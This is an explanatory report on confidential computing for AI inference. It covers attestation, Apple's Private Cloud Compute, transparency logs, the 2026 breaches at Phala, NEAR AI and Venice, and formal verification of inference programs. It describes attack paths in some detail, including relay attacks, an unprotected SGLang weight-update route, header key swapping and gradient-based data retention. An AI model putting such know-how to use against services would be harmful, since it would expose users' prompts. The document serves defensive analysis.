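Steve Van Lare is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) points out that the flaw is in the protocol and leaves the hardware's protections intact. He recommends attesting each machine first, giving a shared secret only to machines that pass, and building the connection from that secret. This stops a machine that cannot attest from acting as a relay. He overstates the protection when he says it makes diversion impossible. The machine in the garage runs the approved program in a genuine TEE, so it would pass and receive the secret unless the check also establishes whose machine it is.

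The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has a working group called SEAT for attested connections. At its March 2026 meeting, recorded in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, one member asked why the analysis considered a leak of only one particular key, and another was puzzled by the assumptions about what attackers can do. The chairs wanted the group to adopt a document on use cases before choosing a solution. In July, the team that wrote the standards draft in the table withdrew it, and some of its members continued with a related proposal, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, which Sardar's team also considers open to relay attacks.

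Sardar wants machines to attest after the handshake instead. By then both sides have the session's secrets, so the report can include a value derived from them. Sardar knew of no attacks on this method as of April, and Google and Microsoft already use it. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard version that leaves TLS unchanged, which matters because the working group's charter forbids changing TLS's existing messages or how it derives keys.

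The application must hold back the prompt until the check succeeds. According to the IETF's November 2025 *SEAT* minutes, participant Paul Wouters doubted that formal analysis could show that applications do this. Another participant, Jonathan Hoyland, noted that if a machine attests repeatedly over one connection, the protocol alone does not prove that every report came from the same device.

The extra messages add little delay compared with attestation. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) includes preliminary timings by Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems. Opening a connection and producing a report took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD hardware and 1,020 milliseconds on Intel hardware. Verifying the Intel report took another 340 milliseconds. A basic network connection between neighbouring machines took less than two milliseconds, although a link between continents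 would be much slower.

### Sharing keys without giving them to the operator

A large service runs many identical machines, or replicas. If a client encrypts a request to one replica's key and that replica fails, the others cannot decrypt the request. A restarted machine also needs its old key to read an encrypted disk. The replicas could share a long-lived private key, but somebody has to distribute it, and an operator who distributed the key could read every request.

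In ordinary Kubernetes, the key server trusts the control plane, the software that manages the machines, to identify the program requesting a key. Whoever runs the control plane can give their own program a false identity. Confidential AI treats the control plane as hostile and releases keys based on attestation instead.

A model's developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key broker, a program that runs in its own confidential virtual machine. The developer also gives the broker a policy that specifies which software may receive the key. The customer stores the encrypted weights on its own disks. A machine that wants to run the model sends the broker an attestation. If the attested program and its startup settings match the policy, the broker sends the key, and the machine decrypts the weights in protected memory.

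Replicas can obtain a shared request key in the same way. The operator can start a hundred new machines during a busy hour, and each can decrypt requests from waiting clients without any employee handling the key.

Whoever controls the broker's policy controls the key, since they could approve a program that leaks it. The client therefore has to verify the broker and its policy as well as the replicas. Sharing one key also increases the damage from a break-in, because an attacker who extracts it from one replica can decrypt requests meant for all of them. PCC avoids this by giving each node its own keys and having the user's device wrap the request key separately for several nodes.

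### Making one user hard to target

Apple assumes that a well-funded attacker could physically break into a few PCC nodes. Its requirements for PCC include non-targetability, which means an attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the system broadly.

Apple certifies individual nodes, which makes it difficult to divert requests to an outside machine. It takes high-resolution images of each node's components during manufacturing, then inspects the node again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. The node receives a certificate only after these checks, and users' devices send requests only to nodes with a certificate. A node that somebody compromised after certification might still be accepted, so Apple also uses what it calls target diffusion to stop anyone from steering a particular user's requests to such a node.

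Target diffusion starts with the request's metadata, the only part the load balancer can read. It contains only a single-use credential and the information needed to choose a model, with nothing that identifies the user or device. The credential lets Apple reject unauthorised requests without learning who sent the valid ones.

### Single-use credentials from blind signatures

With a blind signature, Apple's server signs a user's numbered token without seeing it, so when the token comes back with a request, the server can't use the number to look up whose it is.

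In the basic RSA version, the server has a public key (n, e) and a private exponent d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d returns the original number modulo n (the remainder after dividing by n). The device generates a random token and computes its hash, h. It also picks a random blinding factor, r, and sends the server

b = h · r^e mod n

The server checks that the device is entitled to a credential and signs what it received:

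b^d = h^d · r^(ed) = h^d · r mod n

The device divides by r, which leaves h^d, a valid signature on the token. It can later attach the token and signature to a request, and anyone can confirm that (h^d)^e = h mod n. The service records the token as spent so that nobody can use it twice.

For example, suppose n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, with h = 5 and r = 2. The device sends 5 · 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. The server returns 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. Dividing by 2 gives the signature, 14, and 14³ mod 33 is 5, which matches h. The server handled 7 and 28 when it signed, and it receives 5 and 14 with the request. A different h with a different r could also have produced the 7, so the server cannot link the request to the signing. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and the standard scheme also pads the hash.

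The protection depends on the server signing everybody's tokens with the same key. Signing one person's tokens with a special key would make them recognisable later. Using each token immediately after it was issued could also reveal its likely owner, so devices can collect tokens in advance.

### A relay that hides the sender's address

Every internet connection also reveals a network address, which often identifies a household or company. PCC uses a protocol called Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) to hide this address from the service. The device encrypts its message for a gateway at the service and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the device's address but can't read the message. It removes the address and forwards the message to the gateway, which decrypts the outer layer. In PCC, the prompt inside remains encrypted for the chosen nodes.

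| Party | Device's address | Request metadata | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Yes | No | No |
| Apple's gateway and load balancer | No | Yes | No |
| Node that processes the request | No | Not needed | Yes |

Someone who controls both the relay and the gateway can match addresses with requests, and someone who watches the traffic on both sides can try to do so from the timing and size of messages. OHTTP also does not remove names from the prompt, so an attacker who has compromised a node can read the author's name in a signed letter sent to it.

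### The odds of reaching a compromised machine

Before a device sends a request, the load balancer gives it a list of some of the nodes, and the device wraps the request key only for those. Apple intends this to limit a single compromised node to decrypting a small portion of requests.

Suppose a service has N machines, of which an attacker has compromised k, and each device encrypts to s machines chosen at random. There are C(N, s) possible lists, and C(N − k, s) of them contain no compromised machine. The chance that at least one compromised machine can decrypt a given request is therefore

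1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

With made-up values of N = 10,000, k = 10 and s = 40, the chance is 1 − C(9,990, 40) / C(10,000, 40), or about 4%. If devices encrypted to all 10,000 machines, it would be 100%. With a list of ten, it would drop to about 1%, but all ten machines would be busy at once more often.

The 4% overstates what the attacker sees directly, because normally only one machine on the list processes the request, and the chance that it is compromised is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. To read the rest of the 4%, the attacker would have to copy the ciphertext from the network and bring it to a machine that can decrypt it.

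The risk also grows with each request. If someone sends 100 requests, each with a new random list, there is about a 98% chance that a compromised machine could decrypt at least one of them, and a nearly 10% chance that a compromised machine processes at least one. Target diffusion stops an attacker from choosing whose requests these are, but some of a regular user's requests may still be exposed.

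An attacker who also controls the load balancer can put a compromised machine on every list, raising the share of lists that contain one from 4% to 100%. But the load balancer does not receive the sender's identity, so the attacker has to do this to everyone or to random requests. Doing it to everyone leaves a pattern, because each of the ten compromised machines then appears on about 10% of lists, compared with 0.4% under an honest load balancer.

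Apple says the selection is statistically auditable for this reason. The audit is harder in practice than this calculation suggests, because PCC's load balancer favours nodes that are likely to be ready. An attacker who made the compromised nodes appear only twice as often as they should would be much harder to notice, but would also gain much less.

If the attacker also controls the third-party relay, they can identify which request came from a chosen person's address and have the load balancer put compromised nodes on that person's lists alone. A hundred altered lists among millions would barely change the overall counts, so an audit of the whole service could miss them.

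## Publishing the software and logging every release

A user cannot learn from a matching hash what the software does or whether other people's prompts go to the same software. An operator can address both problems by publishing its software and recording the hash of every release in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which outsiders can detect a removed or altered entry.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

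Most transparency logs use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, which is the same structure that Linux's dm-verity uses to check model weights. Suppose a log holds eight releases with hashes h1 to h8. The operator computes h12 = hash(h1 ‖ h2), and computes h34, h56 and h78 in the same way. The next level contains h1234 = hash(h12 ‖ h34) and h5678, and the root is hash(h1234 ‖ h5678). The operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

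An inclusion proof shows that one release is in the log, without the user having to download the rest. For the third release, the proof consists of h4, h12 and h5678. The user's device gets h3 from the machine's attested measurements and computes:

- h34 = hash(h3 ‖ h4)
- h1234 = hash(h12 ‖ h34)
- root = hash(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, the release is in the log. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million releases contains about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the full list of hashes.

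A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose a researcher saved the root, hash(h1234 ‖ h56), when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The researcher recomputes the old root from the first two and the new root, hash(h1234 ‖ hash(h56 ‖ h78)), from all three. If the operator had since replaced the third release, h1234 would have changed, and the operator could not find three hashes that produce both roots.

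### Witnesses against a second log

Both proofs would still pass if the operator kept two logs. It could show one user a log containing a release that copies prompts, and show everyone else a log without that release. Each log would be consistent with its own past, so nobody would notice until the user and the researchers compared the logs' root hashes.

Independent witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an outside organisation that stores the latest root it has seen and asks for a consistency proof whenever the log grows. It adds its signature to the new root only if the proof is valid. Users' devices reject any root without enough of these signatures. With five witnesses and a minimum of three signatures, two conflicting logs would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both.

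Without such checks, users still depend on the log's operator. The web has public logs of the certificates that identify websites, but Sachde noted in November 2024 that browsers did not confirm that every certificate they accepted was in a log. Instead, they required two signed promises from log operators for each certificate, which protects users unless the operators collude.

### Apple's publication rules

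Under its 2024 rules for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple logs the measurements of all code that runs on a PCC node, and users' devices send requests only to nodes running logged releases. Apple also publishes the software image of every production release, including the operating system and applications, so that researchers can compare it with the log. The images include the bootloader and Secure Enclave firmware in unencrypted form, which Apple had not provided for any earlier platform.

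Apple can run PCC software before publishing it. It allows itself 90 days from the log entry to publish, or until the relevant software updates are available, whichever comes first. The delay probably exists because PCC shares code with iPhones and Macs, so an early image could reveal a security fix that those devices haven't received yet. During the delay, a user's device may send a prompt to software that no outsider has been able to inspect, because the device requires only a log entry.

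Apple likens the log to the one that protects encryption keys in iMessage. Its 2024 posts about PCC do not mention outside witnesses. Researchers can use Apple's tools to check the log's consistency, and users can view transparency data stored on their own devices, as Dittmar and colleagues point out. A user who suspected a second log could compare that data with what researchers see, though few are likely to.

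Apple has published source code for only some security-critical parts of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), under a licence that limits its use. The first release, in October 2024, covered the code that creates and checks attestation reports, the PCC program on users' devices, the filter for outgoing logs and the research tools.

Apple's Virtual Research Environment is a set of tools that runs on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can download any published release, start it in a virtual machine and send prompts to a demonstration model. Ordinary programs run as they do on a real node, but Apple adapted the kernel and the startup process for the virtual machine, so researchers cannot fully test those two parts this way.

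Apple also pays for reports of flaws. In 2024 the maximum rewards were:

| Flaw | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running any code with any permissions through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Reading request data outside the protected nodes through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Reading request data from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
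| Accidental disclosure through a configuration fault | $50,000 |

These amounts may have changed. Apple overhauled its bounty programme in October 2025 and raised the top award to $2 million. Waichulis's *Security Bite Podcast* (2026) discussed major changes to the programme in September 2026.

### What inspection finds and misses

A researcher at the security company Sentry earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in how PCC nodes start up. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) attributes the flaw to darwin-init, the program that downloads the rest of the node's software and unpacks it with full administrator rights. Darwin-init did not check where the unpacked files would end up, so an attacker who supplied the node's configuration could plant files elsewhere on the node. The researcher used this to redirect the node's telemetry, including telemetry about inference, to an outside server.

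Apple's publications made this discovery possible. The researcher found the flaw using the Virtual Research Environment and could see in the published source that a function for validating part of the configuration was empty. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, the public record of the flaw, lists it as fixed in PCC release 5E290.3. Before that release, nodes running the flawed program would have passed the devices' checks because the log contained their releases.

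Even without source code, inspectors can learn a lot from a binary, the machine code that a processor runs. They can tell whether an image contains a shell, which servers its programs contact and what changed since the previous release, and they can run the programs and watch what they do. Subtle faults are much harder to find. Dittmar and colleagues note that PCC's binaries contain no symbols, the names that programmers give to functions and variables, so a researcher has to work out each function's purpose from its instructions. An empty validation function that would stand out in source code is easy to miss among millions of unnamed instructions. A developer who wanted to leak data could also disguise the leak as an ordinary mistake.

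Some faults are visible only in the live service. Devices that use PCC have a long-lived token, which they use to obtain the single-use tokens sent with requests. According to Apple's documentation, the service checks that the two belong together, but Dittmar and colleagues combined tokens from different Macs and still received answers. They also used the same single-use token two to five times before the service rejected it. Neither fault revealed anyone's prompt. The gateway that checks these tokens runs outside the attested nodes, so a user's device cannot verify the gateway's software.

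### Detection after the fact

A log cannot stop an operator from releasing software that copies prompts. Suppose Apple, under pressure, logged such a release on 1 March, and devices could start using it that day. If Apple published the image 90 days later, on 30 May, and a researcher needed two weeks to find the copying code, users would have been exposed for three and a half months. If Apple withheld the image, researchers would see a log entry with no matching software. That would be suspicious, but they could not tell from it what the release did.

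The log mainly prevents Apple from secretly making a special release for one user, since the device would reject software without a public entry. Apple also couldn't erase the entry later. This should deter an operator that cares about its reputation, if somebody examines each release.

Devices could wait for a review before accepting a release, but then urgent security fixes would also have to wait. A release with a known flaw also stays in the log permanently, so the client needs a way to reject it. Tinfoil, whose clients compare measurements with the public log Sigstore, was still testing two such features in 2026. One lets a customer accept only a chosen release, and the other checks that the evidence is recent.

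Even an accurate log and a correctly working device cannot rule out software that secretly keeps data. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates this with two programs that process photographs. The paper concerns Apple Reference Image, a camera mode announced in September 2026 that sends raw photographs to PCC for authentication. Both programs processed the photograph, but the second also calculated and kept a gradient, the set of adjustments that would train a small neural network on the photograph.

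A gradient can contain the whole input. A simple network layer multiplies the pixel values x by weights W and adds constants b. In training, the adjustment for the constant bᵢ is δᵢ, and the adjustment for the weight Wᵢⱼ is δᵢ · xⱼ. Dividing the second by the first gives the original pixel value xⱼ, as long as δᵢ isn't zero. Husain and Nguyen recovered a photograph, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of retained data.

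Husain and Nguyen put two programs in the log, the second of which contained gradient code, and both passed attestation. The programs returned identical image files for 27 photographs, so a user could not have told them apart by the results. An inspector who opened the second program could have found the gradient code, so the result is mainly a warning against treating a log entry as approval. The test used a small imitation of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and the researchers do not suggest that Apple trains on users' photographs. They recommend restricting what the software can store or send out and having independent experts verify those limits.

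### Reproducible builds

Published source code is easier to study than a binary, but an outsider needs evidence that the operator built the running software from it. A reproducible build provides this evidence because anyone who builds the same source gets an identical binary. A researcher downloads the source, builds the software, and checks that its measurement equals the one in the log. Not every customer has to do this, because several independent groups can rebuild each release and publish their results.

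Most software does not build reproducibly without extra work. Compilers may insert the date or a folder name into their output, and files may end up in a different order on another computer. Developers have to keep all these details constant and specify the exact version of every tool and library. Outsiders also cannot recreate the binary's digital signature without the signing key, so they have to leave it out when they compare their own build with the published one.

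Software for GPU inference is especially hard to reproduce. An engine such as vLLM depends on a long list of other packages, many of which developers download as ready-made binaries. Nvidia does not publish the source code for some of its compilers and mathematical libraries, so a researcher can check that the operator used Nvidia's official version of such a library but cannot rebuild it.

Some build tools tune performance by timing several versions of a GPU routine and keeping the fastest. Two versions may differ by only a microsecond, so the same tool can choose differently on two runs. An engine that compiles routines after it starts causes another problem, because it creates code that was not in the original image. Operators can avoid both problems by saving the tuning choices as part of the source and compiling every routine in advance, but they must repeat this work for each type of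 GPU.

Model weights need separate treatment because training usually involves too much randomness, data and hardware for anyone to repeat it exactly. The developer can publish the hash of the finished weights and treat the weights as an input to the build. This proves that every user gets the same model, but it doesn't prove how the developer trained it.

The table compares what outsiders gain from each level of publication.

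| Published material | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still has to trust or work out |
|---|---|---|
| Binaries only | The software that runs, and its observable behaviour | The purpose of unnamed code; rare or disguised behaviour |
| Binaries and source | The same, plus the design and stated purpose of the code | That the operator built the binaries from this source |
| Source and a reproducible build | That the running software matches the source | The compiler and any closed libraries; flaws that no reviewer notices |

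PCC falls between the first two rows because Apple publishes binaries for the nodes but source code for only some parts. Dittmar and colleagues criticise the lack of reproducible builds, without which researchers cannot confirm that even the published source matches the binaries.

Tinfoil publishes the source code and uses the log to link that code to each measurement. A signed record from a build service can establish this link without a rebuild, but customers then have to trust that service. Publishing the source doesn't mean anyone competent has read it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) therefore distinguishes review by the company itself, by an outside party and by the wider community. Its survey found that people were more comfortable sharing data with more transparent systems, although some misunderstood what transparency involved.

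### PCC on Google's servers

Software logs do not show whether someone has tampered with the hardware. Apple inspects its own PCC servers during manufacture and installation, and published an audit report on its controls over these steps for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026). When PCC expanded to Google's data centres in June 2026, Apple needed a way to track machines it had neither built nor housed.

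Apple maintains an append-only ledger of all Google Cloud hardware in the Private Cloud Compute (PCC) fleet. InfoQ (2026) reports that the ledger tracks every physical component separately. An unapproved part installed later should have no valid entry. A part altered before registration could still receive one, so Apple also requires attestation from two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. Apple's announcement does not specify whether outsiders can read the ledger or whether users' devices check it.

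Apple has extended its transparency promise to the software underneath the confidential virtual machine, including the host's firmware and operating system. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) announced that Google and Apple had developed an open-source host system for this purpose, but did not link to the code.

Apple has promised live research-mode nodes, which matter because the new system depends on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU that an ordinary Mac doesn't have. Researchers could use the nodes to test for faults in the real hardware and the connections between its parts, though Apple would control access through its bounty programme.

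At a conference that month, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level scale for cloud AI security. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Level 0 relies on company policy, Level 1 adds auditable machines, and Level 2 adds verifiable transparency and non-targetability. Level 3 also covers hardware tampering and side-channel attacks. The scale is Apple's own, and its new system is meant to reach Level 3, but outsiders could confirm this only with the promised material.

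In June, Apple promised to publish all binaries for the Google nodes, provide research tools and access to live nodes, and release an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year. There is little public evidence that it has done so. In July, InfoQ still described the guide and programme details as forthcoming. Apple revised the guide that month, but Google Cloud does not appear in any of the chapter titles that ConductAtlas recorded. ConductAtlas found no further change to the guide's front page between 14 August and 21 October, and Apple's security research blog had no new post about PCC by 9 October.

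In November, Husain and Nguyen still based their description of the Google system on the June announcement. Apple may have released some of the material without a blog post, or after October. But these records do not show that by December 2026 outsiders could inspect the Google nodes as they could already inspect the software for Apple's own servers.

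## Breaches, audits and proofs of the software inside

Publishing software protects users only if someone finds its flaws before an attacker does. In November 2026, serious flaws came to light at three companies that sell inference inside TEEs. Attackers had been able to read prompts at Phala and NEAR AI, and a researcher reported that an insider at Venice could read the answers to encrypted prompts. The hardware worked as designed in all three cases.

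The three companies' systems depend on dstack, an open-source framework for running applications in confidential virtual machines. Miller describes how a prompt usually travels through such a service. The user's software encrypts the prompt for a protected machine. A gateway, which may belong to a reseller such as Venice, forwards the encrypted prompt and handles any unencrypted data. A proxy on the protected machine then decrypts the prompt and passes it to the inference engine.

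### Phala's server in bypass mode

Some of Phala's production traffic went through a server in developer bypass mode, a testing state that did not use the TEE's protection, although customers could reasonably assume that a TEE protected every prompt they sent. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, an ordinary system outside any TEE. Phala published a preliminary incident report and then a detailed one. Kang, citing the detailed report, writes that the attacker could read inference requests. Miller believes that a properly used TEE would have stopped the attack. He counts it among the leaks that the canary campaign uncovered.

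A strict client could probably have detected the problem. A machine outside a TEE cannot produce a valid attestation report. If the bypass was a setting inside a TEE, a measurement that covered the setting would not have matched the approved value. But most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, whose customers connect to OpenRouter's servers, not Phala's. Direct customers could easily skip the check. According to Phala's product page, *Private Inference*, developers only have to change one web address in their existing code. They can save a receipt number from the response "when you need proof," but the receipt arrives after the server has read the prompt.

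Phala lost its OpenRouter traffic because of the breach. OpenRouter had sent it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November. Phala showed only 648,000 tokens for 11 November, and Miller found no traffic after that. OpenRouter therefore seems to have cut Phala off well before announcing on 22 November that it had dropped three providers. Miller points out that TEE-based providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens, so even one of them among the three is more than their share, though three is a very small sample.

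Phala had suffered another breach in June that also began outside the TEE. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in the Phala Cloud API, an interface for managing confidential virtual machines. An attacker used the flaw to add a startup script to other people's machines. The script may have read the machines' decrypted environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. Phala wrote in its *Post-Mortem* (2026) that it had undone every unauthorised change, banned the accounts involved and emailed the affected customers.

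In that attack, the TEE kept the host out, but the management interface let an outsider change what ran inside. On the Phala model servers that Miller had examined a month earlier, the measured configuration included the startup script. If the customers' machines worked the same way, anyone who compared measurements after the attack would have seen a difference.

### NEAR AI's unprotected route

At NEAR AI, the attacker got into the protected machine itself. The company used the inference engine SGLang, which, like other engines, has administrative routes. One of these, meant for updating the model's weights, could run code hidden in the data it received. SGLang's developers expect operators to protect this route with an administrator password, but NEAR AI never set one. The only barrier was the company's own proxy, which was supposed to block such requests from outside, and a flaw in the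 proxy let one through.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, acknowledges that an attacker could have observed requests on one inference server on 8 November, including requests in confidential mode. Miller dates the intrusion to between 6 and 8 November. The company says this was possible because confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the protected environment.

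A TEE also does not protect the rest of a network from an intruder inside that network. The attacker moved from the inference server to an internal system behind Private Chat, a discontinued product, and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment that ran outside the TEE. Two customers' access keys appeared in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

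NEAR AI replaced its credentials, fixed the SGLang flaw on all its inference servers and notified the users whose account details or agents the attacker had taken. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) lists several details the company had not disclosed by 10 November, including which versions of SGLang were vulnerable and whether it had contacted the people whose prompts passed through the server that day. A company that keeps no record of confidential requests may be unable to identify those people.

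Leo, the AI assistant in the Brave web browser, runs its chats with the model GLM 5.3 Flash in a TEE that NEAR AI operates. The Hacker News noted that NEAR AI had not said whether the affected server handled any of these chats. The configuration file that Miller cites for the missing password is the one for GLM 5.3 Flash. This suggests that the model's servers had the same weakness, but not that the attacker reached them.

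Attestation could not have revealed the intrusion, because the attacker took over approved software after the machine had measured it. But it did make it possible for outsiders to find the weakness beforehand, because NEAR AI publishes the code and configuration behind its measurements, and the configuration set no password.

### Venice's reply key

Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models* describes the company's private inference with end-to-end encryption, which should prevent Venice itself from reading a conversation. The prompt is encrypted, and the protected machine must also encrypt its answer, so the user's software sends a public key with each request and keeps the matching private key.

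Venice uses a message format that NEAR AI designed and that Phala kept as an older option. The format puts the user's public key in a header outside the encryption. Venice's server rewrites this header on every request, according to company documentation that Miller cites. An insider, or anyone who broke into Venice's servers, could put their own key in the header, and the protected machine would then encrypt the answer for them.

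KTibow, a security researcher who traces which companies actually serve resold models, reported the flaw in November. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could recover the rest of the conversation, because a model's answer can repeat what the user wrote earlier. Miller calls it a "backdoor surface", but both he and KTibow describe what an insider could do, not an actual theft.

Venice's design relied on the company carrying the header not to alter it, although end-to-end encryption is meant to remove the need for that trust. Attestation could not have exposed a swapped key, because the attestation report identifies the machine's software and key, which would both be genuine, but not the user's reply key. A careful reader of the published code could find the flaw, however. A safer format would put the reply key inside the encrypted prompt, where a reseller could not replace it without destroying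 the prompt.

### What volunteers caught and missed

Volunteers do most of the outside checking of these services. Miller describes their basic method, which is to collect the attestation evidence and look for any way the host could change what runs, or what it can reach, without changing the attestation.

This method found several problems at Phala months before the breach. Miller's automated registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, requests fresh attestation evidence from each provider every day and checks eight aspects of it. In May 2026 it recorded that Phala's own model servers were running a development version of the operating system, which included an SSH server. A measured startup script installed a login key that the operator supplied, so Phala's staff could log in to machines that passed attestation. Phala could have fixed this by switching to the production version, which has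 no SSH server.

*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) reported in August that the Phala gateway behind Venice also ran a development version. The gateway built its program at startup from a cache that survived restarts, so the measurement did not cover the exact program. Somebody able to alter the cache might have changed the program without changing the measurement. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had also reported production traffic passing through Phala software in bypass mode, a problem Miller considers similar to the one in November. None of these reports shows that the breached server was one the volunteers had examined, but together they gave Phala ample warning that test settings were reaching production.

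The warnings at NEAR AI were more specific. Teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July, dozens in all. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy blocked outside access to those routes. But they missed both things the attacker needed, the route that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Teemoon later admitted that its audits had "recorded the open door" but not the way through it. Setting a password would have closed the route even if nobody had found either flaw.

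Nobody noticed Venice's reply key for months, although four volunteer reviews had examined the same code since March. Miller wrote one of them and Bednar wrote two. Bednar had built a program that encrypts prompts on the user's computer before sending them to Venice, and he wrote in August that Venice's infrastructure sees ciphertext. This was true of the prompts, but Venice could have arranged to read the answers.

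Miller's registry had the same limitation. In a snapshot from around May, it covered 22 models at four providers, and only one model, on Venice, passed every automated check. Several of the others failed only because a server did not respond or a model name was out of date. The registry carries a warning that passing does not guarantee end-to-end privacy. NEAR AI received the higher of the registry's two grades, largely because it records configuration changes on a public blockchain. This makes it harder for an operator to change the software secretly, but does not reduce the number of bugs in it.

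This may explain the volunteers' uneven results. They looked mainly for places where a dishonest operator could interfere, such as a login key in a startup script. Finding the NEAR AI attack in advance would have required an ordinary security test of SGLang and the proxy, which is a much larger job.

### Professional audits and bounties

According to Miller, the only professional audit of the software behind these services is the security firm zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack. All three companies build on dstack, so the audit was useful to each of them. But NEAR AI's flaws were in SGLang, its settings and its own proxy, which an audit of dstack would not normally cover. Miller also knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers this software. Apple does pay researchers who report flaws in Private Cloud Compute, including the one at Sentry.

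Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) summarises the company's paid audit of Meta's system before its launch. The audit found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, and some would have defeated the system's privacy protections. Meta fixed those before users sent any messages, whereas customers of NEAR AI and Phala were already relying on the services when outsiders examined them. Many of the 28 issues came from inputs that the measurement did not cover or data that the software did not validate, much like the problems the volunteers found at Phala. The audit missed the relay attack described earlier.

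An audit also applies to one version of the software, and customers need to know that they are using the version that passed, which is difficult when the source code is secret. Imamura proposes running the audit inside a TEE. The developer submits private source code and build settings, and a measured auditing program runs a public list of tests on them. These tests may include automatic bug searches, code review by an AI model and checks of mathematical proofs. The hardware then signs a report that links hashes of the code and build settings to the results. A similar attested program builds the software, so a customer can connect the audit to the running machine without seeing the code.

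The customer still has to judge whether the tests were adequate. An audit that did not cover SGLang's administrative routes would have passed NEAR AI's server, and the signed report would have accurately recorded that result.

### Nine ways to pass verification

In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, Kang's group audited six TEE-based inference systems and identified nine recurring classes of failure. Kang's later summary gives three examples in which verification could pass without evidence that the service had done what the user approved.

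The first is a mismatch between the model the user asked for and the model that answered. Miller's registry records a live case from 5 May 2026, when Qwen3.5-122B answered a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 sent through NEAR AI's gateway. The attestation evidence was real but described a machine running a different model. Hermes Agent, an open-source client, caught the substitution because it compares the attested model's name with the requested one and accepts only an approved configuration for each model.

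In the second, the verifier does not check the generation settings, such as how randomly the model chooses its words. The same program and weights can give noticeably different answers under different settings. An operator could cap the length of responses to save money, and a user who verified only the program and weights would have no evidence of it.

In the third example, there is no evidence that the processor and the GPU took part in the same inference. This can affect privacy directly, because a dishonest host could show the verifier a report from a confidential GPU while an ordinary GPU processes the prompt. The other two examples mainly affect whether customers get the service they paid for, although a substituted program or model could also mishandle data.

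*Is private inference real yet?* lists similar faults in the verification software. NEAR AI's gateway had an empty list of approved configurations, so it accepted any up-to-date machine with Intel TDX, whatever software it ran. Phala's verification program read the signed verdicts from Nvidia's and Intel's checking services without verifying the signatures, so it would have accepted forged verdicts. Miller's registry reused that program and had the same fault. These checks probably looked complete to users because they ran and reported success.

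### What a formal proof adds

An auditor reads some of the code and tests some of the inputs. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program has a property in every possible execution. The developer writes the property as a precise statement, such as "the program never writes to a file", and a computer checks each step of the proof. If an unusual prompt could make the program write to a file, the proof would fail.

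A formal proof establishes how a particular program behaves, and attestation shows whether a remote machine is running that program. A client can use both by accepting only measurements of programs that have such a proof.

Kang's group has built a project called Confine on this principle, in two parts. Verity is a new inference service that the group designed to be easy to verify. For Bastion, the group took an existing small inference program, llama2.c, and proved a narrower set of properties without changing the program. The table lists the main results as Kang states them.

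| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Program | New service designed for verification | Unmodified llama2.c, in compiled form |
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout |
| Correct inference | Proved | Not part of the stated result |
| Where output can go | The requesting client's encrypted channel | One designated private pipe |
| Files | Not part of the stated result | The program cannot create, modify or delete any |
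| Data from earlier requests | Cannot influence a successful response; controls on the reuse of private memory | Not part of the stated result |

### What Verity proves

Verity's first theorem is that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model. To express this in symbols, let R(q, m, s) be the response to request q from model m when data s from earlier requests remains in memory. The theorem then requires that

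R(q, m, s) = R(q, m, s′) for all s and s′

Under this guarantee, replacing all the data earlier users left behind with other data would not change the response. This is stronger than memory safety, which only stops a program from reading or writing memory it isn't allowed to use. A memory-safe inference engine could still wrongly use another patient's entries in its key-value cache, because it is allowed to read that cache.

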